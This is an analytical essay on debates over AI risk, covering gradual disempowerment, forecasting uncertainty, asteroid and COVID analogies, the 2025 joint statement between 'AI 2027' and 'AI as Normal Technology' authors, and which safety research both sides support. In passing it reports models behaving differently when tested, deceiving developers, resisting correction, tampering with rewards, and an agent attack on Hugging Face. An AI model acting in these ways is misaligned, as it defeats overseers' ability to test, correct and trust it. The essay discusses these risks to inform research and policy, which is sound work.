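A small risk each year can also add up to a large one over decades, which can make slow change seem safer than it is. Suppose that each year brings a 0.3 percent chance of an irreversible loss, such as a permanent dictatorship. The chance of such a loss within 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^50, or about 14 percent, which most people would consider very high for something irreversible.

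The yearly chance may rise as AI takes over more of what governments and firms need from people, but new laws and better institutions may reduce it. The next table shows what happens if one of these effects is stronger than the other.

| Yearly chance, starting at 0.3% | Chance in the 50th year | Total chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5 percent a year because correction is faster | 0.02% | 5% |
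| Stays the same | 0.3% | 14% |
| Rises by 5 percent a year because the drift is faster | 3.3% | 47% |

Now suppose everything happens at half the speed. The process takes 100 years instead of 50, the yearly chance starts at 0.15 percent, and it changes by 2.5 percent a year instead of five. The three totals stay almost the same. A slower process lowers the total risk only if correction doesn't slow down with it, so that people can make more repairs for each step of the drift.

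Slow diffusion therefore helps only if people use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor have some reason to expect this, since legislatures can act within a few years and AI may take decades to spread through the economy. But a government may also wait until the effects are obvious, and by the time it responds, at least as much damage may have been done as in a faster process. The starting figure is invented, and the true chance might be zero. Whether to act on such uncertain risks is a separate question.

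### What research could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that limits AI when its rivals don't could also fall behind them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes starting with measurement. Researchers could track the share of national income that goes to AI as distinct from other capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major business decisions they make. For politics, researchers could study whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand and whether voting still changes what governments do. Several of these would be hard to measure, because a manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends still appears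 in the records as the person who decided.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many AI systems acting together. It places much of the remedy outside the models, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer defences outside the model, so they could support much of this work without sharing the fear of existential catastrophe.

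Technical research can also help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. These delegates would need to be aligned well enough to stay truthful and loyal to their users even when the company that sold them would profit from something else. Researchers could test groups of delegates on a problem in which each user gains by defecting but all lose if everyone does, and measure whether the delegates reach an agreement that their users understand and can enforce.

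## An asteroid, a pandemic and whether uncertain or distant risks can wait

Nobody can measure the yearly chance that people will permanently lose their influence, or the chance that a misaligned AI system will cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly thought might hit the Earth. Scott Alexander compares it to COVID-19 in early March 2020, when many people thought the danger was too uncertain to act on.

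### The asteroid that missed

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and some of its possible orbits would have hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. On 18 February 2025, NASA's estimate of the chance of an impact rose from 2.3 percent to 3.1 percent, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). New data halved the figure the next day. Within a week it was down to 0.004 percent, and the International Asteroid Warning Network announced that there was no significant chance of an impact over the next century (IAWN, 2025).

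The odds of an impact commonly rise before they fall sharply, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains. If the asteroid's possible positions on that day in 2032 form a line 50 times as long as the Earth is wide, with every position equally likely and the Earth somewhere on the line, the chance of an impact is one in 50, or two percent. Better measurements shorten the line. If it shrinks to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to one in 32, or about 3.1 percent. Once the line no longer reaches the Earth, the chance is zero.

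The asteroid had about a four percent chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view in the spring of 2025. Most people assumed nobody would see it again until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. But astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it against a sparse background of stars. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) notes that researchers had suggested observing it in early 2026 almost a year in advance. The observations succeeded, and astronomers now expect the asteroid to miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres (Scientific American, *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*).

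### Two kinds of uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid to illustrate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something that is already settled, like the number on a die that someone has rolled under a cup. The asteroid was either on course for the Earth or it wasn't, so better measurements could remove the doubt. *Stochastic* uncertainty comes from events that have yet to play out, like the roll of a die still in somebody's hand. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecast such as a ten percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects stochastic uncertainty, which further observation is unlikely to resolve.

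"AI as Normal Technology" puts catastrophic misalignment in the same class as the asteroid. The fear depends on assumptions, for example that people would give great power to a system that takes its instructions too literally. The paper argues that research can help show whether such assumptions hold for the systems people are building or planning.

In the AI Futures Project response, Alexander and his colleagues argue that the distinction fails even for nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Separately, two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war or of an AI catastrophe at either zero or 100 percent. Everyone else lacks facts that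 could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Alexander and his colleagues concede that AI is the harder case, but they think the difference is one of degree.

The point about perfect foreknowledge goes too far, because it would also erase the difference between the die under the cup and the die in the hand. The practical question is whether anybody can find out in time, and both risks involve some things people can find out and some they can't. A spy might discover a plan to invade Taiwan, but nobody can discover today how a general will react to a false alarm in 2031. Researchers can test whether a particular way of training AI produces systems that deceive their developers, but they can't measure how careful companies will be in ten years. Alexander is therefore right that the difference is one of degree,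 though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research can remove part of the doubt about misalignment.

Alexander also asks why the standard applies only to misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, but nobody has a precise model of that either, and AI might conceivably strengthen trust.

### Where the probabilities come from

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using risk estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

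The first is induction from similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing different data might change the estimate by about 20 percent. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

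A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Some researchers have tried to model AI by assuming that a system as capable as a person will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, a forecaster couldn't deduce from it whether people could control the system.

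The remaining option is a subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example comes from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
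| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, and few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Well-informed people can therefore remain far apart after months of argument, though these figures are older than today's AI models and the same people might answer differently now.

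Careful calculation doesn't necessarily make the estimates agree. In his contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, far below the 7 to 35 percent he associates with the contest. He also warns that an average can mislead when the inputs are this uncertain. If there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is zero and a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the average is 3 percent, which isn't the true risk in either case.

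A forecaster's good record is almost no evidence that she can judge the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below one percent. Her mistakes affect only one event in 100 and barely change her score on those, so her average Brier score is worse by roughly one part in a million. The random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take about a million squared, or a trillion, forecasts to detect the difference. A forecaster could therefore greatly overstate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from her record.

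Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that self-selection affects estimates of AI risk, with people who believe AI can change the world more likely to become AI researchers and people who worry about existential risk more likely to take up forecasting. People also interpret the same probability differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

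These are good reasons not to treat three percent as a measurement, but they don't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate it, arguing that those who want restrictions have to prove their case. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have little basis for their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

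Another reader pointed out that all the risk from AI depends on human activity, while an asteroid's path doesn't unless somebody tries to divert it. A forecaster who puts the risk from AI at one percent may therefore already be assuming that companies and researchers will work hard on safety. If so, the low figure is no reason to stop that work, just as confidence that we could deflect an asteroid would be no reason not to deflect it.

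### Restrictions that reasonable people can reject

The dispute over numbers matters because governments might act on them. A one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development. Some people also count everyone who might ever live, which makes even a tiny probability outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

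Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans open AI models restricts the people and companies that use them, so it owes them an explanation they could accept. It can't meet that standard by citing forecasters who put the risk at three percent, especially when others put it near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they thought the government was exceeding its authority.

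Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should practise *value pluralism* by preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. They also want policies to be robust, meaning helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Licences for AI models do badly by these standards, while public money for defences against AI risks does well. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private organisations using forecasts, so a charity can legitimately fund alignment research because its staff believe in a ten percent risk.

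The principle is attractive but hard to apply. Alexander asks whether rules against bias in AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor presumably support, would pass the same test, since people disagree about what counts as bias. The principle also covers only one side of the choice. A company that trains a system that might endanger everyone is exposing people to a risk because of its own controversial belief that the system is safe, which many of them could reasonably reject. The state routinely restricts people who endanger others, and it doesn't always wait until everyone agrees about the danger.

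Similarly, a robust policy, in the sense of one that does no harm if the risk is zero, may do very little if the risk is high. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways wanted policies to help in that case too, which would sometimes require measures that some people oppose.

### The cost of waiting for proof in 2020

In his second reply, Alexander accepts the distinction between speculative and other risks but argues that it still leads to bad decisions. His example is the economist Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg Opinion column of 3 March 2020, *Bill Gates Is Really Worried About the Coronavirus. Here’s Why*. Cowen divided people into "growthers" and "base-raters". Growthers saw that cases appeared to be doubling about every seven days, which would turn 1,000 cases into 16,000 in four weeks. Base-raters replied that major pandemics had lately been rare and that the SARS and Ebola outbreaks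 had largely petered out. Cowen didn't know who was right, but he was becoming more worried.

Britain's delay in responding to Covid-19 may have increased the number of deaths. The government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) calls the response "too little, too late". Modelling for the inquiry suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) puts the reduction at 48 percent and quotes the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, calling February 2020 "a lost month".

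The inquiry also concluded that the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, which complicates the appeal to liberty. Waiting until the danger was beyond dispute probably restricted freedom more than acting earlier would have. A government that refuses mild restrictions on AI because the evidence is weak could likewise end up imposing severe ones in an emergency, with no time to justify them.

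But COVID-19 in March 2020 was a much better understood danger than misaligned AI is. The virus was already killing people, earlier pandemics provided a reference class, and epidemiologists had models of how infections spread. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, it probably wasn't a speculative risk. Alexander anticipates this objection and answers that many people treated it as speculative at the time, insisting that there was "no evidence" it would become a pandemic. He is right that people reasoned this way, but it doesn't follow that AI risk is growing as the virus was.

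A single example is also easy to choose with hindsight, and Alexander himself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. He says he is only asking people to use their best judgement under uncertainty, rather than treat being very uncertain as a reason to act as if they were certainly safe. This is sound advice, but Narayanan and Kapoor might not disagree with it. Alexander admits that they never explicitly tell policymakers to ignore speculative risks. They say that governments should address existential risk with measures that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. The two sides differ over measures that would be a serious mistake if there were no danger.

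### Why a speculative risk is a reason to look

Astronomers resolved the doubt about 2024 YR4 because people had built telescopes and automatic warning systems before the asteroid was discovered, and used them as soon as it appeared. When it seemed that they would have to wait until 2028 to learn whether it would hit the Moon, they looked for a way to find out sooner. Nobody objected to using telescope time on a risk that might be zero. If misalignment is the same kind of risk, the comparison supports a large research effort.

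The comparison supports study more readily than restriction. In the earlier example, there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is zero and a ten percent chance that it is 30 percent. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a restriction that fully prevents it would do five. Without further knowledge, the expected harm from doing nothing is 0.1 × 0.3 × 100, or three units, so the restriction isn't worthwhile. If research could reveal which case is true, the government would impose the restriction only in the dangerous case, and the expected harm would fall to 0.1 × 5, or half a unit. The research would therefore be worth up to the difference, 2.5 units.

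Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers, as they reject similar ones. But the reasoning requires only a real possibility that the risk is large, a chance that research will show whether it is, and a willingness to act on the answer. Their own definition of speculative risk includes the first two conditions.

This is in some tension with their newsletter essay, where they write that, unlike with asteroids, there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about existential risk from AI. If that could never change, research could not settle the matter, and misalignment would not be a speculative risk in their sense. They may mean that little such evidence exists yet. That reading makes the two essays consistent and the need for new evidence more urgent.

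However, AI is harder to study than an asteroid. Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Astronomers also had to measure only one orbit, whereas a reassuring result about today's models may not hold for next year's. An experiment can show that a system deceives its developers, but a failure to find deception doesn't show that there is none. Research may therefore keep reducing the doubt about misalignment for a long time without removing it.

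The two sides disagree about which research is underfunded. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do. Alexander says this is false unless they define safety research very narrowly, because papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. Each side could be right under its own definition of the field. But if the aim is to settle whether a speculative risk is real, Alexander's figures matter more, because we learn little about deceptive alignment from a study of biased hiring software.

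Astronomers had also agreed in advance that the network would issue a notification if the chance of an impact exceeded one percent, so nobody had to argue about the threshold while the odds were rising. Governments could likewise decide now which experimental results would justify which restrictions on AI. People who reject today's forecasts might accept a rule that takes effect only if a specific danger appears, and such a rule would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification.

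### Planning for a danger decades away

A distant risk can also seem able to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and decline to look beyond it. Because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability, they think people will be better able to prepare for what comes next once that world has arrived.

They don't say when that might be. Alexander guesses 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between the first factories and electricity, but stresses that the figure is his own. He expects very powerful AI much sooner, but argues that some early work would be worthwhile even if they are right. He cites climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and unaffordable housing as problems that people wish earlier generations had tackled.

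These examples show that delay can be harmful, but people could see most of those problems developing. Doctors knew they were prescribing antibiotics, and city officials knew how many houses their cities were building. Somebody preparing now for the AI of 2080 has much less evidence to work from. Alexander accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, and claims only that early work on them still has some value.

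Others are confident that people will have plenty of chances to act later, a position Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct as the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people can simply choose not to build a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and his co-authors add that even a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy was automated, so people would have many opportunities to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would help much, because a superintelligent system could make money on financial markets or manipulate the people meant to restrain it.

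Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe in such a system, so they have less reason to discount the later checkpoints. But even at an early checkpoint, an official who can refuse permission for a new system needs a reliable test of whether it is dangerous, and researchers have to develop that test before the official has to decide.

### What an early start is worth

How much is gained by starting now depends on how much warning people will get. A simple calculation needs four quantities:

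- *p* is the chance that AI systems with a dangerous kind of misalignment will ever exist.
- *q* is the chance that they cause a catastrophe if they do exist and nobody has done research to prevent it.
- The *early reduction* is the fraction of this risk that research would remove if it started now.
- The *late reduction* is the fraction it would remove if it started only after a clear warning.

The gain from starting now is *p* × *q* × (early reduction − late reduction). With invented values of 0.1 for *p*, 0.2 for *q*, 0.25 for the early reduction and 0.10 for the late one, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.3 percentage points. The risk would be 2 percent with no research, 1.8 percent with a late start and 1.5 percent with an early one.

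The late reduction depends on the length of the warning. If the research needs ten years to achieve its full effect and progresses steadily, four years of warning would allow four tenths of the full reduction, which is 0.10.

| Warning before the danger arrives | Late reduction | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 4 years | 0.10 | 0.3 percentage points |
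| 8 years | 0.20 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10 years or more | 0.25 | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute almost every input. They would say that nobody has grounds for choosing any particular *p* or *q*, and that *p* may be zero, in which case the gain is zero. They would expect a long warning, because they think dangerous behaviour will first appear in mild forms. They would also doubt that early research reduces the risk as much as assumed, since it may concern the wrong kind of system. If early research removed only ten percent of the risk, it would do no better than research begun with four years' warning.

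Alexander would choose a higher *p* and *q* and a much shorter warning. Recent experience supports the shorter warning, since Anthropic had at most three months' notice of reaching its threshold for automated research. Reaching one company's threshold is not a catastrophe, but such short notice is a reason not to count on ten years' warning.

The formula doesn't include how far away the danger is. If people knew the danger would arrive in exactly 60 years, they could wait 50 years and still finish the research, so they would gain nothing by starting now. The case for starting early depends on the chance that the danger will come much sooner than expected. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's median forecast can still take that chance seriously.

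Some kinds of research can also wait longer than others. Detailed design work on systems that nobody knows how to build can probably wait, because much of it would be wasted. Training researchers and learning how to detect deception take years and are likely to be useful for many kinds of AI, so postponing them is riskier.

Research on warning signs has to come first, because earlier warning leaves more time for all the other work. Astronomers also put detection first. NASA plans to launch a space telescope, no earlier than September 2027, to search for undiscovered dangerous asteroids.

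## The 2025 joint statement and the safety research both sides support

People can support research on warning signs whatever they expect from AI. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* to look for other things they could all support. The online magazine Asterisk published their 11 points of agreement as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

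The agreement is useful evidence because the two sides disagree about most of what usually motivates safety research. If people who expect superintelligence soon and people who think the idea is incoherent want the same research, the case for that research doesn't depend on which side is right.

### A workshop that found no quarrel about the near future

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. In July 2025, he, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, had attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find questions about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't. Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland then helped revise Carlini's draft until it represented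 everyone's views.

Lifland and Kapoor had shown some agreement earlier, in May 2025, when they debated at an event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, both wanted policymakers to make the capabilities of AI models more transparent and to prepare the state for shocks such as sudden job losses.

Some of the agreement about forecasts comes from cautious wording. The group thinks it possible that AI will outscore the best human experts on nearly all current tests by 2027 or 2028. None of its members would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Very few outcomes would contradict either statement. The agreement about what to do is more informative, because the group calls on companies and governments to take specific steps.

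### Normal until strong AGI

Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence (*strong AGI*) exists, and that it won't be one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. It would also learn, adapt to new situations and work autonomously at least as well as they do.

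The reasoning is that until strong AGI exists, people can move to the tasks AI can't yet do, and those tasks are bottlenecks that limit how fast everything else can go. Strong AGI would remove this limit because it would learn the new tasks better than people could.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore name a result that would show their view had failed or stopped being useful, though they don't expect it to happen. They think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so a laboratory can't produce it just by building larger language models. The system would have to learn from the real world, which would slow its development. If strong AGI arrived gradually in this way, they think their framework might still be helpful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought strong AGI would more likely than not arrive within a decade, and gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033.

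The conditional also makes it easier to be unsure. Someone who gives strong AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035 can expect AI to be an abnormal technology if it arrives and a normal one if it doesn't, and can prepare for both. This doesn't require mixing the two worldviews, which Narayanan and Kapoor warn can produce an incoherent position.

However, the boundary between the cases is less sharp than the definition suggests. In a footnote in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* forecasters add that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it masters most jobs long before the rest.

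Some events of 2026 point that way. The group had described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long. But in May 2026, Narayanan and his colleagues wrote that there was mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. The group had also expected AI to speed up research, but not dramatically, by automating parts of it. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress doubled, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is dramatic.

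Neither development shows that strong AGI is near. But agents don't need to match people at everything to cause serious trouble, as the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated. "Normal" in the joint statement means that AI is still subject to the usual bottlenecks, and AI can be normal in this sense and still be very dangerous.

Narayanan still held a version of the conditional in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

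### Two expectations and the results of 2026

The group expected AI to *saturate* most existing benchmarks within a few years, meaning it would match or beat expert humans on every task in them. They thought this could happen even with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles designed to test how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent.

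By September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) had reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and by that measure Astra had not saturated the test. Progress was still fast enough that the group's expectation looks sound.

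The two sides disagree about what benchmark saturation would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks have poor *construct validity*, meaning they don't measure what people think they measure. A model could solve every problem in a programming test and still be unable to replace a programmer. The *AI 2027* forecasters agree that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real-world ability, but they think it is smaller, and they consider some benchmarks important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

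SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, shows how a benchmark can either overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training, which would inflate their scores. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

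One alternative is to give AI a long, realistic task and study closely how it does the work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. These evaluations are easy to do badly. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan and his colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google also hadn't released the code or the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied an existing system.

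The group also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. A study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, supports this expectation. They gave agents unpublished research questions from human researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor include an essay on this subject, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in *at a glance*, a list of their main essays.

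The expectation for 2029 already looks doubtful in at least one field, mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many contain proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Whether this counts as discovering science independently depends on how much people contributed and on whether mathematics counts as science.

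### What both sides want done now

The most important point for safety is alignment. Everyone in the group agrees that nobody has solved it for current systems and that, on the present course, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

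This is a significant concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument about staged adoption depends on early trials exposing badly behaved systems.

Both sides oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* forecasters worry more about a takeover, but they are also more open to giving AI authority eventually. They say it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities once somebody has rigorously shown that the AI is aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan objects to AI systems owning companies even if they are aligned.

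The group also wants the law to require developers to disclose their safety measures. Developers would have to publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors would examine models during and after training. Auditing during training now looks especially wise, because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was still in training. The group would also protect whistleblowers and give outside researchers a legal "safe harbour" to test models without fear of punishment.

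This will work well only if governments employ people who understand it. The group wants governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry, evaluate models that affect national security and coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.

Both sides think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic. They want information about new capabilities, safety methods and incidents to reach the public quickly. This will be hard, as Anthropic showed when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

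### Which research each view supports

The joint statement lists four kinds of alignment research worth funding: interpretability, monitoring of the reasoning that models write down, scalable oversight and the science of generalisation. The next table adds four areas. In it, "stated" means people on that side have endorsed the position in writing, and "inferred" means the position follows from their other arguments.

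| Research area | What researchers try to do | Normal-technology view | Superintelligence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | Important (stated) | Important (stated) |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Catch bad plans by reading the steps a model writes before it answers | Important (stated) | Important (stated) |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge work that is too long or difficult to check unaided | Important (stated) | Important (stated) |
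| Science of generalisation | Predict how a model will behave in situations unlike its training | Important (stated) | Important (stated) |
| Alignment of far-superhuman systems | Make AI that greatly exceeds people pursue what they intend | Low priority (inferred) | Extremely important (stated) |
| Incident reporting | Record failures so that others can learn from them | Important, with legal duties to report (stated) | Companies should disclose safety incidents quickly (stated) |
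| Study of real misuse | Find out how criminals and other attackers actually use AI | High priority (stated) | Useful but secondary (inferred) |
| Defensive tools | Use AI to find weaknesses and stop attacks | High priority (stated) | Useful now (stated), but not enough against superintelligence (inferred) |

Seven of the eight areas remain worth funding if AI is a normal technology. Models will still have faults that tests miss, people will still have to check work they can't fully follow, and attackers will still use whatever AI they can get. The eighth, aligning far-superhuman systems, loses most of its urgency, though this is uncertain because Narayanan and Kapoor support research on aligning "current and future AI systems" and don't say how far ahead they mean.

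The two sides often want the same research for different reasons. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect better interpretability and auditing to help catch faults like the sepsis predictor's reliance on earlier prescriptions. *AI 2027* is more concerned about a model that hides its real goals. Solving either problem requires finding out what a model is actually using to reach its answers, which will be much harder if the model is hiding something.

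Scalable oversight is similarly useful on both views. In the May 2025 debate, Kapoor expected people to have a lasting role in monitoring AI and checking its work, while Lifland thought AI would take over the monitoring too after a brief period. Better oversight methods will be useful to millions of workers for decades if Kapoor is right. If Lifland is right, people will need them for only a few years, but the methods will have to be ready very soon.

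*On different worldviews*, a blog post whose author leans towards the normal-technology view, doubts that this view motivates much research of its own. It compares the view to a null hypothesis, the default assumption that nothing unusual is happening. This comparison underestimates how many questions the view leaves open. Narayanan's team measures how reliable agents are, and he and Kapoor want studies of how people misuse AI and whether defenders can keep up. But the post is probably right that an alarming hypothesis attracts researchers more easily than a default assumption.

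### How much safety research needs the existential premise

Agreement about future research does not show how much existing work depends on fear of an existential catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the academic literature to try to find out. They worried that closely associating AI safety with existential risk would drive away researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field and make people who reject the existential argument resist safety measures generally.

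They searched two large databases of academic papers for terms related to AI combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers after they removed duplicates. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give a clear need for safe AI as a motive or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk, listed here from most to least common:

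- **Noise and outliers**: corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data causes errors.
- **Lack of monitoring**: people can't see what a system is doing or why.
- **System misspecification**: developers misunderstand or misstate what the system is for.
- **Lack of control enforcement**: the system's goals differ from what people want, or nobody has made it safe in its wider setting.
- **Unsafe exploration**: a system that learns by trial and error does harm while learning.
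- **Adversarial attacks**: somebody alters the inputs or training data to make the system fail.
- **Non-stationary distributions**: conditions change after training.
- **Undesirable behaviour**: an agent rewrites its own code, tampers with its reward or resists correction.

The papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the smallest group. The most common kind of work develops and tests practical algorithms, for example to keep a classifier accurate when some of its data are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like that in aviation or nuclear power. They stress that they don't want to diminish research on existential risk.

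The review is good evidence that a large amount of safety research makes sense without a belief in superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about the field's balance, because it mostly covers peer-reviewed papers. It leaves out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which host much of the discussion of existential risk, and includes only some of the work that AI companies publish. Its search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most current research on AI agents.

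The number of papers is also a poor measure of which dangers they reduce. A method for handling mislabelled photographs may make a medical scanner safer and do nothing about a model that deceives its developers. Nor is the reason someone starts a project a good guide to who will benefit from it. Research on agents that resist correction, for example, began largely as theory about very advanced AI, but it could help a company whose current agents ignore instructions to stop.

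### The call to fund research on risks

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of AI policy, partly by funding research. They think research funding is a rare area where compromise between the camps is healthy. A government can't both ban and encourage open models, but it can fund two research programmes at once.

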